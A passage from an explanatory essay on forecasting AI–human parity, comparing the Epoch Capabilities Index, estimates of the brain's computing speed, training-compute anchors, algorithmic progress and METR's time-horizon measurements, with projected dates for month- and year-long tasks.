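The capabilities, difficulties and slopes all have to be estimated from the scores, which is possible because some models have been tested on several benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and a model scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the logistic function, the model is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart. If a later model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 88%, it is 2 units above that benchmark and 3 units above the earlier model. That puts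 it 5 units above the easy benchmark, on which it should score about 99%.

Real scores never agree perfectly, so a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Neither version uses release dates or the amount of computing used in training, so the upward trend in the results is not built in.

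The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope doesn't change the predictions either. The model has 255 parameters (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes), but the scores can determine only 253 of them. Ho and colleagues fixed the other two by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

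Percentage differences on the index mean nothing because they change with the choice of scale. On the original scale, GPT-5 scored 35% to 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the version of Claude; on the current scale, it scores 15% higher. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the absolute values "meaningless by themselves" but treats the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, the index can support a straight-line forecast even though it has no true zero.

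### What the intervals of the index depend on

Lewis replies that the logistic function fixes the intervals of the ECI much as the bell curve fixes those of IQ. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 88% takes 2 units of capability, and going from 88% to 98% takes another 1.9. If scores instead rose in a straight line from 0% to 100%, the second improvement would be only about a quarter as large as the first.

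Ho and colleagues tried this straight-line version. It accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic function, and the two did about equally well at predicting scores left out of the fit. We therefore can't tell from present data which intervals are right. More data might make it possible, as it did in chess, where the logistic curve replaced the bell curve because weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted.

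A more serious assumption is that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. Suppose that AI progress is slowing while each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability. Small gains in capability would then produce large gains in score, and progress could look steady. The equation can separate the two effects only if the curves share a shape. Without that assumption, statisticians would have to use a method like Mokken scaling, which recovers only the order of the models.

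The opposite approach is to use only benchmarks with equal slopes, which gives the Rasch model. One unit of capability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. This is a proper interval scale, but it measures success at answering the questions, and how that relates to general capability is as uncertain as before.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Developers design tests that separate current models from one another, and Epoch AI favours widely used benchmarks that no model has yet mastered. The index therefore depends partly on what people expect AI to be good at next. According to Ho and colleagues, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions would be the same.

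Lewis suspects that this has already distorted the trend. From 2024 onwards, developers released many benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies introduced models trained to reason at length. In Lewis's analysis, the slopes of these newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of the older ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration in 2024, which could partly reflect the new tests. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since benchmarks may have become better at separating models while the index still measured those models correctly.

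Even the ranking can fail when people are added to the index. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the reverse pattern. Giving each person or model a single score can't reproduce both results, so the paper's analysis uses four separate abilities. This is a deeper problem for parity than Walsh's, because changing the scale can't put people and models in a single order.

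### Three replies

One reply is that the broad trend doesn't depend much on these choices. Lewis agrees that another reasonable link function would change the gaps between particular models but not the general picture. Ho and colleagues refitted their index 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

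This is good evidence that later models are better and that no single benchmark creates the trend. It supports the ordering of the models and a rough picture of past progress, but it is much weaker evidence for a parity date. In the invented series above, the scores and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.996, yet their forecasts differ by four years because extrapolation magnifies the effect of small differences in curvature. Omitting benchmarks at random also can't reveal a bias that the whole collection shares.

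Another reply is to use a unit that people already understand. Vaintrob is less concerned about METR's time horizons, which measure capability in human working time. Ten hours is twice five hours, and a human baseline such as one month of work has a definite place on the scale.

Time horizons and the ECI seem to give opposite pictures, since one grows exponentially and the other in a straight line. Ho and colleagues found that the two are closely related:

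time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Under it, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year in C corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold each year. As far as the formula holds, extrapolating either measure gives the same date for a given milestone, because a straight line in C is also a straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon. The invented series gave two dates because a score and its logarithm can't both follow straight lines.

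Lewis objects to treating working time as a measure of capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time, that update would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that AI ability may be rising roughly linearly, and that time horizons may grow exponentially because people need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them.

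That is a strong objection to saying that Opus 4.6 is more than twice as capable, but a forecast of when AI will complete month-long tasks doesn't depend on that claim. If the trend continues, human working time is an adequate scale for forecasting that date for tasks like those METR timed, but the date isn't a forecast of when AI will reach human-level ability in general.

The last reply is that a scale can be useful for prediction without being a true measure of anything. In the discussion under Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one reader said that engineers list the outcomes they need to know and the quantities they can measure, build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements, and keep checking it. A commenter on Vaintrob's essay likewise asks for an example in which a simple change of scale put past progress on a straight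 line and the line then failed to continue.

Thermometers partly support this view. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers made from them give different readings between fixed points such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Yet both were useful before physicists had a theory of temperature. Lewis thinks AI is a harder case because different measures of it show differently shaped progress overall, and there are few fixed points to check them against.

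This reply supports the forecast better than the other two because it replaces a question about the true scale with a testable one, whether straight lines on a given scale have predicted later results. The record so far is short. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted to their index in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. A parity forecast usually has to extend the line much further than a year, to a human baseline that the index will lack until people take the same tests.

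Even a perfect scale does not make a trend continue. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, and money is a ratio scale with a familiar unit. But another reader of the essay pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it has, it would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

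## Comparing computers with the brain

The earliest forecasters of parity avoided the problem of scale by measuring machines in operations per second. Speed is measured on a ratio scale, so its growth rate has a definite meaning. The human baseline is harder to measure, because the brain doesn't carry out instructions that anyone can count. All estimates of its speed are indirect, and the highest is more than 300 billion times the lowest.

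### Estimates of the brain's speed

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which detects edges and motion, as robot vision programs do. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points. A vision program needed about 100 instructions per point, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10^9, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

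Scaling up by size is the weak step. In an earlier version of the calculation, Moravec scaled the same retina figure by the number of neurons and got a lower result, 10^13. He checked the higher figure against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue was about a thirtieth as fast as the estimate for the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This comparison is weak support for the estimate, because almost any fraction would have been as easy to explain.

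Moravec used the figure of 10^14 to forecast that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with computers of that speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, decades after his forecast date for the hardware.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil made similar estimates from other parts of the brain. Models of the auditory system suggested about 10^14 operations a second for the whole brain, and a simulation of the cerebellum suggested 10^15. Kurzweil adopted 10^16 to be cautious. He expected supercomputers to reach it early in the 2010s, $1,000 computers to reach it around 2020, and software to match human ability by 2029. He thought copying a particular person's mind would take more like 10^19.

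In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared four methods of estimating the answer. One counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each receives a signal every one to ten seconds. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A second method scales up from one part of the brain, as Moravec did, and a third compares how much information brains and computers can move around.

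The remaining method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020) discusses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. This limit applies to the brain, but a computer that imitates the brain inefficiently may need more operations than the brain performs.

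After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, with the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He added that the software might be very hard to create.

The range that Kendiukhov cites comes from Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016). Much of the spread reflects the estimates' different aims. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom put a real-time simulation of the brain's neurons and their spikes at about 10^18 FLOP/s, and one that includes the chemistry inside the cells at about 10^25. A forecaster interested in machines that can do a person's job has no obvious need to include the chemistry. The median of 10^19 therefore combines estimates made for different purposes, and is not Sandberg's best guess at what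 AI requires. In the 2016 paper, Sandberg argued that the energy needs of AI may have little to do with those of a simulated brain, because AI could work with high-level ideas instead of reproducing billions of neural firings.

### From 2001 to 2059

The highest estimate in that range is 26.6 doublings above Kendiukhov's 2019 computer. At 18 months per doubling, computers would reach parity around 2059. The 2019 computer was already 11.7 doublings above the lowest estimate, which the same trend passed in 2001.

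The TOP500 lists show when the fastest supercomputer actually reached each level.

| Estimate of the brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Basis | Date on Kendiukhov's trend | First TOP500 leader to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | Lowest that Kendiukhov cites | 2001 | Earth Simulator, 2002 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, from the retina | 2004 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 2009 | Roadrunner, 2008 |
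| 10^16 | Kurzweil's cautious figure | 2014 | K computer, 2011 |
| 10^19 | Median that Kendiukhov cites | 2029 | None by November 2026 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith, very probably enough | 2039 | None |
| 10^25 | Highest that Kendiukhov cites | 2059 | None |

The trend described hardware fairly well, and Kurzweil's date for supercomputers was right. But growth slowed rather than holding steady at a doubling every 18 months. Speed doubled about every 14 months from the Earth Simulator to the K computer, then about every 23 months from the K computer to LineShine, the leader in 2026.

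Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, has a peak speed of about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so Moravec's forecast that cheap hardware would match the brain in the 2020s was close. Kurzweil's figure for the brain is a hundred times higher than Moravec's, and his forecast that a $1,000 machine would reach it by 2020 was too early.

### How fast the fastest computer is

LineShine's speed of 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s is less than a quarter of the median estimate for the brain. That speed comes from a test in which the computer solves a large set of equations in high-precision arithmetic. LineShine also ranks first on another test, which depends more on moving data, but Xinhua gives its speed on that test as 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about a hundredth of the first figure.

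AI programs mostly use low-precision arithmetic, which is faster. According to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Otkrytye Sistemy, 2026), the American supercomputer El Capitan reached 1.67 × 10^19 FLOP/s on a test that allows low precision, and two other American machines also exceeded 10^19. LineShine came fourth on a test of this kind in June, and experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) doubted that it was the world's fastest computer for AI. The record speeds on the three tests differ by a factor of about 760, so the starting level is also a matter of judgement, and the choice moves the parity date by 14 years at Kendiukhov's growth rate.

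Much of the fastest hardware is no longer in the ranking. The journalist Weng Binkai (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that the combined speed of all 500 computers rose by 4.4% in six months, to 1.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At that pace it would take eight years to double. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI computing power companies add each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

An H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. A data centre with 10,000 of them has a peak speed of about 10^19 FLOP/s, which matches the median brain estimate. In 2024 xAI opened a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, or about 10^20 FLOP/s, and companies have built larger ones since. On this measure, AI hardware passed the median at least five years before Kendiukhov's date. A data centre would need the equivalent of a million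 H100s to reach 10^21 FLOP/s, the level that Carlsmith thought very probably enough.

Weng cites an estimate that the world's AI companies have installed the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Their combined peak is about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and the highest estimate for a single brain is nearly 700 times that. The same chips equal 15 million brains by Carlsmith's central estimate and 1,500 by the median estimate.

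### What the crossings showed about intelligence

The supercomputers that passed the lower estimates showed no sign of human intelligence. Scientists used the Earth Simulator to model the climate and Roadrunner to simulate nuclear weapons, and in 2008 no program on any computer could hold an open-ended conversation. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, computers have been fast enough to run a human-level program since 2008, but nobody had written one by then.

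Modern AI also supports this reading, because it can do a great deal with less computing speed than the brain estimates suggest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token, or fragment of a word. Each parameter takes about two operations, so writing 100 tokens a second requires about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a quarter of the lowest brain estimate. The model can write working programs and solve university-level mathematics problems. The Earth Simulator had enough speed and memory to run it in 2002.

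However, nobody could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2002. Its training required about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would have taken the Earth Simulator 2,900 years.

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the computation needed for training as the threshold. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the total number of operations needed to train a mind, rather than the number per second needed to run one, as Moravec and Kurzweil had. The paper uses biology to make this estimate in six ways, called anchors.

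The lowest anchor is a human lifetime of learning. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 operations. The highest anchor, about 10^41 operations, counts the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history. The other four lie in between and are based on training a large neural network, which needs more data as it grows. Cotra estimated when someone could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Weighting the six anchors gave a median date of 2050, which Cotra moved to 2040 in a 2022 update.

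Google's language model PaLM passed the lifetime anchor in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and it was far from transformative. This is only weak evidence about Cotra's forecast as a whole, because she gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight. Training computation is the more relevant quantity, since it includes the work of producing the program. But the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, even more than the estimates of the brain's speed, so the forecast depends mostly on how one weights them.

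### Algorithms lower the threshold

A fixed hardware threshold assumes fixed software. If better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation, the amount of computation that counts as human level falls every year. In the formula for a moving human baseline, this is a baseline that shrinks. If training computation grows at a rate r and the requirement falls at a rate a, then

t* = ln(H0/A0)/(r + a)

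where H0 is the computation that human-level AI would need with today's algorithms and A0 is what developers use today.

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the requirement falls by relating a model's capability, C, to its training computation, F:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with computation, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Developers usually improve algorithms and increase computation at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore measured k within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe but differ in size, so the differences in capability should come from computation. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the computation adds 0.39 units of capability.

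With k known, they could calculate b for other models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from computation alone, a developer would have to multiply F by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls about sixfold a year, halving in less than five months. Cotra had assumed it would halve roughly every two to three years.

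The estimate is very uncertain because k is in the exponent. One Llama family gives a fourfold improvement a year and another gives twentyfold, and the full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assumed that better algorithms save the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs, an assumption they could not test with their data.

Other estimates differ about as much. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the improvement at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress when they trained models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better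 model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, which suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew less than twofold a year. The experiment used small training runs and left out the later stages of training, so it may have missed much of the progress at AI companies.

Algorithmic progress still has a large effect on the parity date. Suppose that human-level AI needs 100 times the computation of today's largest training run, and that the computation used in the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year. If algorithms don't improve, parity takes 3.1 years. If their efficiency improves sixfold a year, it takes 1.4 years, and if it improves fiftyfold a year, it takes ten months.

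Ho and colleagues' figures also imply that a trend based on hardware alone would miss slightly more than half of past progress. The most capable models gained 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. Given the uncertainty in k, the algorithms' share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is the physicist whom Carlsmith interviewed about Landauer's principle, and is now the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models that it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were ahead of all earlier models. Outsiders had assumed far more, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).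 A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models may still exceed 10^26 operations, since Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models.

Kaplan's evidence includes models that improved greatly with almost no change in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well after pretraining but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful answers. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but scores only 137. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the scores come from different test set-ups, so small differences mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet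 and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's own scale.

### Hardware as a necessary condition

Moravec argued that computing power limits how quickly researchers can build intelligent machines, because they can't develop programs that their computers are too slow to run. He never thought that hardware was enough by itself. Through the 1970s and 1980s, robotics researchers worked with computers that performed about a million instructions a second. In the 1990s they got machines up to a hundred times as fast, and robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances. Language models also depended on faster computers, since the Earth Simulator would have needed 2,900 years to train DeepSeek-V3.

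Better algorithms also depend on hardware, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computation to the power 0.45. In this model, ten times the computation with the same staff would make software progress 2.8 times as fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, likewise assume that investment in computation contributes to algorithmic progress. If these assumptions are right, the share of progress that Ho and colleagues credit to algorithms is partly an indirect effect of hardware, and a slowdown in hardware would also slow algorithmic progress. Despite the emphasis on algorithms, Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource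 for AI research.

This is a good argument for including hardware in a forecast of the growth rate, but not for using the brain's speed as a human baseline. If AI needed at least 10^19 FLOP/s to match a person, the date when computers reached that speed would be the earliest possible date for parity. But Carlsmith's 10^15 is an estimate of what would be enough, and a better program might need less. Simulating the brain's chemistry may take 10^25, but AI doesn't have to simulate it. So a machine may pass one of these estimates years after parity or decades before it, and a forecaster can't tell which from its speed alone.

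## Measuring AI by how long its tasks take people

The time horizon measures the work that AI completes, unlike hardware comparisons, which measure what a computer could run. People and AI systems attempt the same tasks, and the time people need measures each task's difficulty.

### From timed people to a 50% point

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

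Skilled people attempt each task while being timed. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4.

AI agents then attempted the same tasks. An agent is an AI model with software that lets it run commands and see the results. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer judged each attempt. For tasks that allowed partial credit, the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance, so every attempt counted as either a success or a failure.

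Agents usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The researchers fit a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task with human time t, and σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The equation closely resembles the ECI's, except that human time determines a task's difficulty.

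The same equation gives the odds of success as (h/t)^β. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 should succeed at 64% of one-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That ratio is typical of the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons. If the curve kept its shape, the agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 34 seconds or less. METR publishes no 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

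A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

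### Whose hours they are

The workers METR times are contractors with an average of about five years' experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are skilled but new to the project, so they take longer than someone who already knows the code. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer.

Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors and maintainers took to fix a small set of real problems in METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. At that ratio, work that takes a maintainer a month would take a contractor 5 to 18 months, which adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings to a forecast.

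Researchers estimated some of the human times instead of measuring them, including those for 21 tasks in the 2025 paper. By January 2026 the collection had grown to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. The estimates are therefore concentrated among the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

Long tasks are hard to time partly because people often fail them. Contractors made 558 attempts at the two sets of longer tasks in the 2025 paper, and 286 succeeded.

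### How the doubling time fell

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From then until o3's release in April 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, compared the trend on the original tasks with that on the enlarged collection.

| Models included | Doubling time on 170 tasks (95% interval) | Doubling time on 228 tasks (95% interval) |
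|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days* |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*Uses the old estimates for models released before 2023.

Growth was faster in the later periods on both sets of tasks, so the new tasks can't be the only reason for the acceleration, but they did make it look larger. The estimated horizons of two older models, both versions of GPT-4, fell by 35% and 57%, while those of the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These revisions made the trend line steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

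The choice of whose times to use can change the slope too. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimates of how long experienced maintainers would need. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. This may be because the maintainers' estimates understate contractors' times most on the easier problems. Weak models' horizons would then be too short, and growth would look too fast.

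A statistical mistake affected the horizons until March 2026. The fitting method penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks, so their curves fall to 50% only among the longest ones, and a shallower curve reaches that point at a longer task length. METR (2026) explained in a technical note that the mistake therefore raised strong models' 50% horizons, while it generally lowered 80% horizons. The correction lowered Opus 4.5's 50% horizon from 320 minutes to 293, the figure Lewis uses.

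By then, few of the test tasks were still too hard for the best models, which also made measurement difficult. When an agent succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon is long but hard to estimate precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

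METR replaced the chart on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new version includes more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than any in the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The doubling time was about 110 days (3.6 months), between the two faster rates from January.

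### When AI could do a month of work

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025. In Time Horizon 1.1, its 50% horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. A work-month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, was 31.3 times as long, or just under five doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours was 8.6 doublings away. The table applies the parity formula to both targets, counting from the model's release. The 80% rows are based on an assumed 80% horizon of 64 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

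| Target | Doublings | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month at 50% | 5.0 | 974 days (July 2028) | 651 days (September 2027) | 442 days (February 2027) |
| Work-year at 50% | 8.6 | 1,676 days (June 2030) | 1,120 days (December 2028) | 761 days (December 2027) |
| Work-month at 80% | 7.3 | 1,429 days (October 2029) | 955 days (July 2028) | 649 days (September 2027) |
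| Work-year at 80% | 10.9 | 2,131 days (September 2031) | 1,424 days (October 2029) | 968 days (July 2028) |

The uncertainty in Opus 4.5's horizon alone shifts the projected dates by about 275 days at the middle rate. The horizon reaches a work-month in April 2027 if it starts from 729 minutes and in January 2028 if it starts from 170 minutes, and the gap is the same for a work-year. The choice of doubling time shifts the work-month date by 532 days and the work-year date by 915 days. METR's correction to 293 minutes delays each date by only an eighth of a doubling, or about 17 days at the middle rate.

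The estimates in the 80% rows are less reliable than the others. Each curve has only two parameters, its horizon and its slope, so the estimates at 50% and 80% are not independent. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the method, points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at long tasks. More successes on long tasks flatten the curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks, even if the agent fails no more of them than before.

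The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon has also grown since the 2025 paper. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 14. The mistake that METR corrected in March accounted for part of that gap. But if the true ratio for Opus 4.5 was 10, the 80% dates in the table are too early by one doubling time.

Opus 4.6 provided the first test of the forecast, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. From the corrected starting level of 293 minutes, the three doubling times give predicted horizons of 6.4 to 8.8 hours for Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours was higher than all three predictions, but the estimate's interval included them all, so it couldn't establish which doubling time was right.

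The November update is a better test because more time had passed. A work week of 40 hours is 2.9 doublings above 320 minutes. Opus 4.5's successors should have reached 40 hours in August 2026 at the fastest rate, in December 2026 at the middle rate and in June 2027 at the slowest. They had reached about that level by November 20. The seven-month doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was therefore too long for 2026, and the two shorter ones were roughly right. The comparison is approximate because METR had changed the tasks again and "about a work week" is a rounded figure.

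Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar forecast in January 2026. Extending the long-run trend from Opus 4.5 gave a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent acceleration continued, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, after METR measured Opus 4.6, she called this forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The work week that METR reported in November is well above her January median but well below her March guess. One noisy measurement, whose interval spanned a factor of 12, strongly influenced that guess.

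Starting again from 40 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length would reach a work-month in July 2027 and a work-year in July 2028. Both dates fall between the table's dates for the middle and fastest rates. They assume that growth stays exponential. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that four different curve shapes fit METR's earlier data equally well but give very different forecasts.

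### Two reanalyses of the human times

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f, that can be steep in some places and flat in others:

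ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log2 t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α is the model's ability, and all the models share β and f. The data determine the shape of f, which may level off but never falls as tasks get longer. In a fuller version, a task can also be harder or easier for AI than other tasks that take people the same time.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. This means a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted results better when the statisticians tested them on data left out of the fit.

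This is a problem for forecasts that treat every doubling as an equal step. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so trends that begin with it include the easier early doublings. A forecaster who extends such a trend to month-long tasks may expect growth to continue at a speed partly due to those doublings.

The later measurements suggest that this effect is limited. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon in Time Horizon 1.1 rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling every 113 days. This entire rise was above the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they find that human time is a good guide to difficulty for AI overall. Their curve can't show whether there are other flat or steep stretches among tasks that take weeks or months, because METR had no data on them.

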